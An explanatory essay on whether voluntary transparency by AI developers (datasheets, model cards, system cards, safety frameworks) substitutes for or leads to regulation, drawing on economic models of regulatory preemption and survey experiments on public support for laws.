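# Voluntary transparency by AI practitioners as a substitute for, or a step towards, regulation

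## What voluntary transparency is and what it is expected to do

Voluntary transparency means that people and companies that build AI systems publish or hand over information about them when no law requires it at the time. They publish a good deal this way, including what data a model learned from, how often it makes errors and for whom, and how its developer fears it might be misused. A disclosure that is voluntary now may become compulsory later, or may already be compulsory in another country.

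Legislators hear from some advocates of voluntary transparency that it makes binding rules unnecessary, and from others that it will supply the text of later rules. Critics say it mostly delays rules that people need. All of them tend to speak of transparency as a single thing, though a company can be open with one group and not with another. For example, a lender in a country with no law on the matter might use a scoring model to decide who gets a loan. It publishes a model card on its website, a short document giving the model's purpose, its accuracy and its error rates for different groups. An applicant with a low score gets a one-line refusal with no explanation. The lender has been open with researchers, journalists and other banks, but not with the applicant.

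### Who is in a position to disclose

From here on, "practitioner" means anyone who builds, sells or uses an AI or scoring system, whether a single professional, a team or a whole company. These three do not have the same freedom to speak.

Individual professionals can disclose the least. A data scientist at the lender can state her own working principles, explain in general terms how scoring models behave, and document a dataset she made independently, but she needs permission to publish her employer's error rates. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the only people who might know the answers to some of the largest questions about AI risk work inside AI companies, under a duty of secrecy.

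A team usually knows its system best and can write almost anything down for colleagues, but releasing that information outside the company exposes the employer to legal risk. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Datasheets for Datasets* when they tested a set of documentation questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the others. On the advice of outside lawyers, they then cut explicit questions about regulatory compliance and asked for relevant facts instead.

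A company can publish only what it knows and owns, which is less when it bought the system from someone else. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that an organisation adopting an AI system rarely makes all the relevant choices itself, because the supplier has already made many of them. A lender that bought its model, for example, may not know what the training data contained, but it does know which of the applicant's details it entered and what score the model produced.

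### What they disclose, and to whom

Documentation of data and models is the oldest of the current forms of voluntary transparency. Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of their proposal in March 2018. They observed that every electronic component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and they wanted the same for every dataset. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions are meant mainly to help the people making a dataset reflect on their choices while they can still change them, and to help the people using it judge whether it suits their task. Gebru and colleagues also said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

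The model card followed in October 2018, from a group that was mostly at Google and included Gebru. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed publishing one or two pages with each released model, covering its intended and unsuitable uses, the data used to test it, and its performance broken down by group and by combinations of groups. The breakdown is the card's main purpose, because it can expose errors that a single accuracy figure would hide. In the paper's worked example, a model that detects smiles in photographs, the card showed that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not.

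Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many kinds of reader. A software developer can use one to decide whether to build on the model, an organisation to decide whether to adopt it, and a policymaker to learn how it may fail. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model might use its card to pursue remedies. There is some evidence that the professional readers respond to cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But downloads measure the interest of people choosing a model, not of people affected by one, such as the refused applicant. She could learn from the lender's card that the model errs more often for people of her age, but not whether it had erred in her case.

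A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, limits and risks. It developed from the model card, which is shorter. Its readers are mostly outside researchers, business customers, journalists and officials, who can compare one release with the last and ask about missing tests.

Safety frameworks cover the developer's practices more than any one model. They set out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has chapters on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports, the redaction of those reports and their review by outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, indexes these frameworks in *Published company policies*, in the hope of more comparison and critique. Readers can compare a framework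 with a rival's or with the company's later conduct.

The last kind of transparency is giving a person the reasons for a decision about them. Google's 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* distinguishes this from what an expert needs. A lay user wants to know in ordinary language why the system made this decision about her, so that she can contest it, while an expert at a certification body wants a fuller technical account of how the system works in general. Neither account can replace the other. Lenders in some countries have long used a short form of the lay explanation called a reason code, which is a standard statement of a factor that lowered a credit score. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that without some explanation of this kind, people can hardly assess whether a system has discriminated against them.

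### Disclosure and promise

Some of these documents disclose what a practitioner does, and others promise what it will do. The lender makes a disclosure when it publishes its error rates, and a promise when it writes that a member of staff will review every refusal. A disclosure is accurate or inaccurate when it is published, but a promise can only be kept, broken or withdrawn later. A reader who mistakes a promise for a description of current practice will be misled, even if nobody has lied.

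Safety frameworks are prone to this confusion because they consist largely of promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and periodic updating among the things that company frameworks share, and describes both as "intentions". Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they made sense only if other companies matched them. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Although the revision weakened the company's commitments, it increased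 disclosure by adding risk reports, which go beyond existing system cards by giving an overall assessment of risk. The person who led the revision conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had easily got the impression of a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Publishing a promise can give it some legal weight. Thierer (2023) relies on this in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the free-market R Street Institute. The paper argues that existing consumer protection law and the courts serve as a backstop when developers fail to live up to what they have claimed or promised. The argument is sound, but it covers only statements that someone has made. The backstop could apply to a lender that publishes false error rates, but not to one that never offered reasons to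 refused applicants, because that lender has broken no promise.

### From a company's own choice to statute

Lawyers class most voluntary transparency as soft law, which Marchant (2019) defines in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Soft law includes documents that a company publishes alone, such as a model card or a list of principles, and codes and standards that companies write together or with outsiders, in bodies such as the engineering society IEEE.

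Governments also create voluntary programmes. Public bodies created 36 per cent of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant. Later examples include the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST issued in January 2023 and the pledges that AI companies have made to the White House. Another is the reporting template of the G7's Hiroshima process. Twenty organisations in seven countries submitted reports in 2025, its first year, according to *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*.

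The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer still to law. The EU's AI Office led the drafting, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the same companies, and following the code is one way to show that they meet them until formal technical standards are ready. Disclosures under the code are therefore only partly voluntary.

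At the opposite extreme from voluntary transparency, the law requires disclosure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires those who use automated decision systems to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legally required disclosure doesn't have to be public. Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose each model's size, data, tests and known risks, with penalties for fraud or omissions.

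### The substitute claim and the precursor claim

The substitute claim is that, for a given risk and a given set of practitioners, voluntary transparency does what a binding rule would do, so the rule is not needed. Google came close to this claim in 2019, when it wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation had been largely successful and that in the vast majority of cases they "will continue to suffice". But it also asked governments to describe minimum standards of explanation for particular sectors.

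The precursor claim is that voluntary practice comes first and supplies the content of a later rule. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords recommended a voluntary AI code that, in a passage Marchant quotes, "could provide the basis for statutory regulation" in time. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) makes a similar argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight whose standards would build on the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and other developers, and it notes Google's support for state laws that require such frameworks. A looser version of the claim is that voluntary practice can prepare people for a later statute even if the statute borrows none of its wording. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025)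 describes soft law in the Gulf states as "proto-statutes", which accustom people to coming duties and train the lawyers and auditors who will enforce them.

The two claims need different evidence. Evidence for the substitute claim has to show that the voluntary practice covers the practitioners and information that a rule would cover, and that the people the rule was meant to protect fare about as well without it. However good the lender's card is, it fails this test if the rule is a duty to explain refusals. If practitioners disclose because they fear a law, their transparency may fade once legislators accept that no law is needed. The comparison therefore has to include what companies would publish if they expected no law.

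Canada's government appears to be converging on its voluntary code for generative AI now that its AI bill has stalled, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). The code may be serving as a substitute for a law, or the government may be relying on it only because it has no law. A third possibility is that voluntary measures help to prevent a law from being proposed or passed. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, reports that many organisations have used their internal guidance to argue against binding rules.

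Similarity between a voluntary practice and a later statute is only initial evidence that the practice led to the statute. Both may draw on the same earlier source, or the legislature might have written the same text anyway. Drafting records and borrowed wording are better evidence than dates. Law can also influence voluntary practice, as it did in two founding documents of voluntary AI transparency. Gebru and colleagues designed some of their datasheet questions to bring out facts relevant to compliance with the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016. Mitchell and colleagues supported their case for breaking down results by group by pointing to a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration mandate that required this for clinical trials.

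### The case for voluntary action and the case against

Much of the case for voluntary action is that companies are better placed than governments to work out which tests are informative. Hadfield and Clark describe a technical deficit in government, where legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones for systems whose behaviour even their designers cannot fully predict. A company can also adopt a framework as soon as its management agrees, whereas the AI Act was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and enacted by the EU in 2024. Voluntary frameworks are easier to revise too. Anthropic's went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and few statutes could have been revised that quickly. Marchant adds that soft law can apply across borders and lets people try several approaches at once. He still considers it a second-best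 solution, though often "the only game in town".

Each of these advantages has a drawback. Ease of revision allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause. Because the companies know more than governments and the public, both depend, as Hadfield observes, on what the companies choose to disclose. In 2019 Marchant forecast that comprehensive AI regulation would not come for some time unless a disaster forced it, and this held for about five years in Europe.

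The most obvious objection to voluntary transparency is that nobody can punish a practitioner who discloses nothing or stops disclosing. Only about 30 per cent of the 634 programmes in the Brookings article publicly mention any mechanism of enforcement or implementation. Marchant expects conscientious practitioners to comply and the rest to stay out, so disclosure would be missing where the risk is probably greatest. He suggests that insurers, research funders, journals and business partners could apply indirect sanctions by making compliance a condition of dealing with a practitioner. They would need information they can trust, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits as well.

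The other objection is that practitioners who volunteer information also choose what it covers. Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to withhold proprietary detail, and one of their two sample cards, for a model that detects abusive comments, lists its training data as proprietary. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google's 2026 proposal more broadly, arguing that the company is helping to define which problems count as AI problems at all. Hadfield and Clark call the general problem a democratic deficit, because private bodies that answer to no electorate decide whose interests to protect and what to give up to protect them. The lender may have had good grounds for publishing its error rates and for withholding the reasons for its decisions from applicants, but the applicants had no say in either choice.

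## How voluntary action can stop a law from being proposed

Companies can keep a law from being proposed or passed by acting before the government does. Economists call this preemption, though American lawyers use the word for federal law overriding state law. The technical director of an association of American appliance makers once said that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of when preemption is profitable, using pollution as an example. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) presents a version simple enough to solve by hand.

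### When a campaign is not worth its cost

The simpler model has an industry, an advocacy group and a regulator. The industry first chooses a voluntary level V of whatever the group wants, such as pollution control. The group sees V and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes k in money and effort, whether or not it succeeds. If the group doesn't campaign, nobody proposes a law. If it does, the regulator proposes a law at level M, and the legislature passes it with probability p. Lyon and Maxwell assume that the industry cannot undo its investment, so it stays at V if the law fails.

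The group values each unit of protection at one. Staying out gives it V. Campaigning gives it M with probability p and V with probability 1 − p, less the cost of the campaign, which comes to pM + (1 − p)V − k. The difference between the two is p(M − V) − k. The group therefore stays out when p(M − V) is no larger than k, which rearranges to

V ≥ M − k/p.

The industry can thus stop a campaign by doing less than the law would require. The difference, k/p, is the average amount the group would have to spend to win one law. If one campaign in five succeeds, for example, the group would pay for an average of five campaigns per law won.

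The industry's own cost is the square of the level it provides, so each further step costs more than the one before. Forestalling costs it (M − k/p)². Doing nothing and letting the group campaign costs it pM² on average. It forestalls only if

(M − k/p)² < pM².

In this model, voluntary action is never worthwhile for the industry if V is too low to stop the campaign, because the industry pays for it when the law fails and saves nothing when the law passes.

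Lyon and Maxwell set M at 0.5, the level at which one more unit of protection would cost as much as it is worth. With k at 0.05, three values of p lead to quite different situations.

| Chance that the law passes (p) | V needed to stop the campaign | Cost of that V | Expected cost of doing nothing (pM²) | Expected legal level (pM) | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.06 | Forestalls |
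| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Does nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.45 | Forestalls |

When a campaign has only a 12% chance of winning a law (p = 0.12), a small voluntary effort by the industry is enough to keep the group from campaigning. That effort is still larger than the 0.06 the group could expect on average from the legislature. The industry is willing to make it because a small, certain effort is less of a burden than a small chance of a very demanding one.

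At p = 0.5 the group has a good prospect of winning and will stay out only if the industry offers 0.40. That would cost the industry 0.160, whereas the law would fail half the time and cost it nothing, so the industry makes no offer and risks the law. At p = 0.9 the industry will almost certainly end up at 0.5, so it offers 0.44. It can offer less than 0.5 because the group saves the money it would have spent on a campaign. This time V is slightly below the expected legal level.

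### Why a stronger threat can bring less voluntary action

With these numbers, the group never campaigns when p is below 0.10, so the industry does not need to act. The industry acts voluntarily to forestall a campaign when p is between 0.10 and about 0.17, does nothing when p is between about 0.17 and about 0.75, and forestalls again when p is above about 0.75. Within each range where it forestalls, a stronger threat brings more voluntary action. But if p rises from 0.15 to 0.3, voluntary action stops.

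This contradicts the usual advice that voluntary measures work best under a strong and credible threat of regulation, advice that Lyon and Maxwell trace to a survey by two economists and an OECD report. It may also explain why companies volunteer when no law seems near. Their example is the Chicago Climate Exchange, whose 28 large members promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that if p rises over the life of an issue, industry may act early, go quiet and then act again. A lull in voluntary action would then not reliably show whether companies still expect a law.

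The middle range of p, in which the industry prefers to wait for the campaign, depends on the campaign's cost, k. The range disappears if k is 0.08 instead of 0.05. In practice companies seldom know k, and Lyon and Maxwell found that this uncertainty can raise or lower the voluntary level. In their simulations, with p at 0.9, greater uncertainty raised the level from about 0.32 to 0.37 where campaigns were expensive on average, because the industry did more in case it faced an unusually well-organised group. Where campaigns were cheap, greater uncertainty lowered the level from 0.45 to 0.39. Stopping a well-organised group would have required a level of 0.5, so the industry did only enough to stop the weakest groups.

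### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues looked for forestalling in American factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation limited them. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affects where environmentalists live. This fits the model, but a state with many environmentalists also has more people who might boycott a polluter or embarrass it in the press, so the correlation doesn't establish that companies were trying to avoid a law.

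Regulators' own accounts also give some reason to doubt that the threat of regulation prompts voluntary programmes. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of the same seventeen chemicals voluntarily. Over the next three years those releases fell by 42 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues thought the programme might have signalled that federal regulation was coming. However, none of the current and former EPA officials interviewed for *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) mentioned such threats as important to the creation of voluntary programmes. By most accounts this one began when large polluters, already cutting releases after a new reporting law had embarrassed them, asked the agency for public recognition.

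Voluntary programmes sometimes follow a law's failure rather than cause it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, then dropped it after lobbyists organised against it. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Industry had defeated the tax by lobbying, but someone who saw only many voluntary programmes and no tax might think it had forestalled the tax by volunteering. Canada's reliance on a voluntary AI code after its bill stalled could be misread in the same way.

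### Who is better off without the law

In the simple model, both industry and the group that wanted the law gain when industry forestalls it. Without voluntary action, the group would campaign and expect pM − k, which equals p(M − k/p), or p times the V that industry offers to forestall the law. With V, the group gets 0.44 instead of 0.40 at p = 0.9, and 0.08 instead of 0.01 at p = 0.12. It does better because V is certain and because it saves the cost of the campaign.

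Maxwell and colleagues proved a similar result for a fuller model, in which both sides lobby and their lobbying determines how strict the law is. Consumers and firms are both better off when forestalling occurs, provided that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Voluntary action strengthens the consumers' position, because if they still fought for a law, they would end up with more protection than if the firms had done nothing. They will therefore stay out only if that leaves them at least as well off as fighting would. These gains are relative to what politics would have produced, which may itself be poor. Maxwell and colleagues show that when consumers outnumber firms, lobbying leads to less protection than would be best for society, and forestalling can lead to even less.

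The model also implies that making campaigns cheaper can hurt the campaigners. Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 0.08. The industry then forestalls the law with a V of 0.34. If a government grant lowers k to 0.05, the industry no longer finds forestalling worthwhile, and the group has to campaign for an expected 0.25, less its costs. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubted the wisdom of subsidising consumer advocacy. But they wanted competition authorities to let firms agree on voluntary standards, since each firm would otherwise prefer to leave the effort to its rivals.

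All this takes p as given, but companies may be able to change it. They might reduce public support for stricter rules, an idea tested in survey experiments that Stanford GSB (2019) describes. They might also give officials less reason to pursue a law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who must gather evidence and persuade legislators to get a law passed. The more a firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator puts in less effort and p falls.

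Whether this does harm depends on the regulator's other options. If she can only legislate, self-regulation still raises welfare. She could push for a law as hard as before, with the same chance of passing it and a better outcome if it failed, so she eases off only if that is better still. However, self-regulation lowers welfare when it comes before a voluntary agreement, which is a target that she and the firm negotiate before she tries to legislate. The firm agrees to a target because it fears a law, and it acts early only to make the law less likely and so obtain a softer target.

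Fleckinger and Glachant concluded that banning such agreements would help where the regulator is a weak negotiator and do harm where she is a strong one. They found that this result holds only if she can influence whether the law passes. If she can influence only how strict it is, self-regulation does not affect welfare. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible for AI. A government negotiating commitments with developers that have already published safety frameworks may settle for less than it would have asked of developers that had published nothing.

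In these models, a law works as intended, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a case in which it does not. One company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it. A weak rule can lead the first company to do only the legal minimum, even when it would have done more with no rule. Nothing would be lost if voluntary action stopped such a rule from being proposed.

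### Boycotts and delay

Advocacy groups can also put pressure on a company directly. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a regulator and an activist who can each act at any moment, so it can show how long each of them waits. The activist cannot impose rules but can start a boycott, which costs both the activist and the firm money until one of them gives in.

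Without a regulator, the boycott makes the firm regulate itself. In 1995, when Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent, and the company dropped the plan after two months. In such cases the ability to self-regulate is bad for the firm, because the activist would have no reason to target it if it could not credibly promise to change.

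Once a regulator is present, the positions reverse, and the firm gains from the possibility of self-regulation while the activist loses. Public regulation involves inspections and paperwork, so it costs both the regulator and the firm more than self-regulation would. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the firm will act. In equilibrium, the firm is just likely enough to self-regulate at any moment to keep her waiting. If self-regulation were impossible, she would step in at once, so the possibility of it delays protection. Boycotts then have a different purpose as well, since they make public regulation more likely without changing the rate of self-regulation. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé's marketing of infant formula, where years of boycotts brought no credible voluntary change but did lead governments to intervene.

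Maxwell and colleagues find that advocates gain when voluntary action forestalls regulation, while Egorov and Harstad find that they lose. The results differ mainly because the papers assume different alternatives to voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues assume an expensive campaign that may fail, which seems closer to dealing with a legislature that seldom passes technology laws. Egorov and Harstad assume a regulator who is ready to act immediately, which seems closer to an agency that already has the power to make rules.

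### How well the model fits transparency

When the model is applied to transparency, V is the information that companies publish voluntarily and M is the information that a law would make them publish. Some of the model's assumptions are then harder to accept. The first is that voluntary action is irreversible. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind cleaner equipment built into a factory, or a logging company that sells an environmental group the right to dictate its methods. But an AI developer can publish a system card with one model and omit it with the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examined the commitments that frontier AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit, observes that companies revise such commitments unilaterally. For example, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

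Suppose we change the model so that the group thinks the industry is as likely as not to withdraw whatever it offers. Each unit of V is then worth half as much to the group, so the industry has to promise twice as much to prevent a campaign. At p = 0.9 it would have to promise 0.89, far more than the law would require, so it lets the campaign go ahead. At p = 0.12 it would have to promise 0.17, which costs 0.028, slightly less than doing nothing. Disclosure that companies can withdraw may therefore be enough to stop a law from being proposed if the law was unlikely to pass, but not if it was likely to. The group could campaign again after a withdrawal, which gives companies some reason to keep their word, but it would have to pay k again, and legislators might have lost interest.

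Disclosure also differs from pollution control in that it can make a campaign cheaper. According to Maxwell and colleagues, the reporting law that embarrassed the chemical companies did this by giving conservation groups information they would otherwise have had to collect. Voluntary disclosure can have the same effect. If a lender publishes data showing higher error rates for older applicants, it has done some of the research for a group that wants a law on credit scoring. As k falls, the V needed to keep the group out rises. A company that wants to prevent a law therefore has a reason to publish reassuring information and withhold information a campaigner could use.

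Lyon and Maxwell (2011) studied this kind of selective disclosure in *Greenwash*. In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly, and it may learn the results before outsiders do. It can withhold a result but cannot lie about one. If it reports one success and is silent about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the activist finds a hidden failure, the firm suffers a penalty such as a boycott. An AI developer that passed one safety test, failed another and published only the pass would be in the same situation.

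With no penalty for selective disclosure, the firm always publishes only the success. A higher expected penalty makes this less common, and the firm's reputation determines what it does instead. A firm that people expect to do badly publishes both results, since the success is a pleasant surprise and the failure is already expected. A firm that people expect to do well may publish neither, because a success would add little to its reputation and a failure would damage it. Activists who punish selective disclosure can therefore lead some of the better firms to publish nothing.

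Lyon and Maxwell show that as outsiders become certain that a firm has the results, firms with mixed records move towards publishing everything, because outsiders take silence to mean bad news. For AI, this suggests that if developers were generally expected to run certain tests, their voluntary reports would be more complete, even if nobody required them to publish the results.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published figure is true. Lyon and Maxwell cite a voluntary greenhouse gas registry run by the US Department of Energy, which let electric utilities report individual projects without reporting their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced theirs. A group that judged companies by the registry would have thought the participants were the better ones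 and might have seen less need for a law.

Some disclosures are untrue. *Nothing but the Truth* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) models companies that have a reason to exaggerate because nobody can verify their claims. An exaggerated claim can forestall a law only if campaigners believe it, and campaigners who have learned to be suspicious will discount honest reports too. Outside scrutiny therefore matters to honest companies as well as to campaigners. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) reports that scrutiny from civil society is one of the main influences on how selectively companies disclose.

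The simple model also treats industry as a single actor. An AI consortium can set terms for its members, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that it cannot bind a company that stays out or someone who modifies a model with freely available weights. If the advocacy group worries most about those practitioners, more disclosure by members will not keep it from campaigning. The model treats protection as a single quantity too, so more V always makes up for less M. But a lender's model card may satisfy a group of researchers, who then see no need for a law, while applicants who are refused a loan still get no reasons. The result that both sides gain from forestalling a law does not cover people the group does not represent.

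Finally, voluntary action can reveal how little compliance would cost. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2014) considers companies that know their own costs when the regulator does not. A company that does a great deal voluntarily makes a law less likely, but as *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Maxwell, 2016) explains, it also signals that its costs are low and risks strict enforcement if a law passes anyway, so companies may hold back. Disclosure is especially revealing. A developer that publishes the results of a safety test to forestall a law could help bring one about, because publication shows legislators that the test exists and that a company can afford to run it.

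## Whether voluntary action lowers the demand for regulation

In the models of forestalling, people who want a law will settle for less if companies act first. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* on more than 7,300 people who might demand environmental laws or help to make them. Fairly modest voluntary steps reduced support for strict laws among activists, officials and ordinary citizens.

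### Experiments on six environmental issues

Malhotra and colleagues first asked people how strongly they supported a strict law, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then described ways companies might regulate themselves and measured the change in support. The scenarios varied in breadth (whether all the firms in an industry took part or only half) and in depth (whether firms took large steps or small ones).

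The activists were 2,374 affiliates of Audubon, an American bird conservation society, and 1,722 people who had signed petitions. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 members of the public and two samples of government officials, of 923 and 608. The table gives the fall in support, in points, when all firms took part.

| Respondents | Large steps | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 20 | 14 |
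| Petition signers | 18 | 11 |
| General public | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Government officials | 11 | 9 |

When only half the firms took part, support for regulation barely changed among the activists and the public. They may have reasoned that the other half would carry on as before unless a law made them change.

If an industry does most of what a law would require, people have good reason to care less about the law. Small steps leave most of the problem in place, yet among activists and officials they reduced support roughly 60 to 80 per cent as much as large steps did, and among the public by about the same amount. This is more favourable to companies than the simple forestalling model, in which half the protection is worth half as much to the advocacy group. Respondents seem to have reacted largely to the news that the whole industry was acting. An industry that only wanted to weaken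 support for a law would therefore do best to take small steps and focus on getting every firm to join.

A fall of ten or fifteen points can decide the outcome when the two sides are close. In simulated contests reported by Stanford GSB, the side favouring regulation won 68 per cent of the time, falling to 16 per cent after small steps by the whole industry and 4 per cent after large steps. The small steps, which were the cheaper option, thus brought most of the political benefit. Stanford GSB's example from outside environmental policy is the e-cigarette maker JUUL, which restricted sales of sweet and fruity flavours to try to prevent a ban on all flavoured products or on all sales in shops.

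### When company action raises support

Voluntary action can also increase the demand for regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people respond when corporations adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or buying cage-free eggs. People might conclude that companies were dealing with the problem and that no law was needed, or the announcement might prompt them to recognise a problem that needed regulating. The results suggested that announced changes can increase support for legislation, though the effects differed with people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler advised legislators to consider using corporate endorsements in their own public information campaigns.

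The two teams asked about different laws, which may explain why their results conflict. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary step, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same step. Suppose someone hears that the big egg buyers have gone cage-free. She learns that the practice is affordable, and a law requiring it would now burden only the companies that have not followed. She might well support that law more, while seeing less need for one that goes much further.

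If this is right, voluntary action weakens support for going beyond current practice and strengthens support for making current practice law. Voluntary transparency could then be a step towards a modest disclosure law but an obstacle to a demanding one. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies may have differed in other ways, such as how much of the industry acted. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the project, uses the example of a single company, McDonald's, giving up eggs from caged hens. Malhotra and colleagues found that even action by half an industry did little to reduce support. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why political orientation made a difference. People may treat a company's announcement as advice and weigh it according to what they think of big business.

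Researchers could test the hypothesis by telling half their respondents that AI developers already publish system cards, and telling the other half nothing. They would then ask some people in each half about a law requiring system cards, and others about a law requiring government approval before a model's release. If the hypothesis is right, the information would raise support for the first law and lower it for the second. If support for both fell, the hypothesis would be wrong.

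### Whether people believe the companies

Swiss evidence suggests that the hypothesis is too simple. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people, based on a national referendum on regulating Swiss firms' conduct in other countries. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. The voluntary codes and the proposed law covered much the same conduct, so under the hypothesis we might have expected support to rise. The hypothesis can hold only if people think a binding rule goes further than a voluntary one even when both require the same thing.

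*Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary from the Swiss national research programme NRP 73, reports that voluntary measures reduce support for regulation if firms accept external audits and keep cooperating across sectors. Audits therefore make a company's voluntary action more likely to forestall a law, as well as making the company more likely to keep its commitments.

In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose repeatedly between pairs of policies for reducing either pesticide use or investment in fossil fuels. Each policy combined company action with some government involvement, with the details varied at random. Having firms report publicly instead of confidentially raised support for a policy by 13 percentage points. Citizens chose policies 37 per cent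 of the time when nobody monitored the reports, and 60 per cent of the time when both the government and campaign groups did.

But people who like a voluntary programme may still want a law. In the same experiment, support rose by 18 points if the government would impose binding rules by 2025, then about five years away, if firms missed the target. A deadline of 2045 added only 5 points. Policies decided by firms, campaign groups and parliament together won about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those decided by parliament alone and 32 per cent for those decided by firms alone. The most popular arrangements let companies take part, had outsiders check on them and kept a law in reserve.

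Kolcava and colleagues also found that when business and campaign groups had designed a policy before parliament adopted it, the share of people who held parliament responsible for the outcome fell by about 5 percentage points, whether the policy had succeeded or failed. The effect is small, but it gives legislators one more reason to prefer a negotiated programme to a law of their own.

Voluntary action may also lower the demand for enforcing existing laws. NRP 73's *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms* (2020) describes a survey of 6,726 people in Germany and the United States, who supported giving public contracts, tax breaks and lenient enforcement to firms that acted voluntarily. Lyon and Maxwell expected regulators to be stricter with such firms because they had shown that they could comply cheaply, but the public might side with the firms.

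### What carries over to AI

In both the environmental experiments and the politics of AI, companies offer less than the law their critics want. But the experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and no campaigner told respondents that a step was trivial or that a company had broken its previous promise. AI companies' announcements draw that kind of criticism within hours.

The experiments also measured attitudes, which people can change without giving anything up. To forestall a law, companies need campaigners to stop campaigning and legislators to drop bills. An Audubon affiliate whose support for regulation falls from 80 to 66 may still sign the petition.

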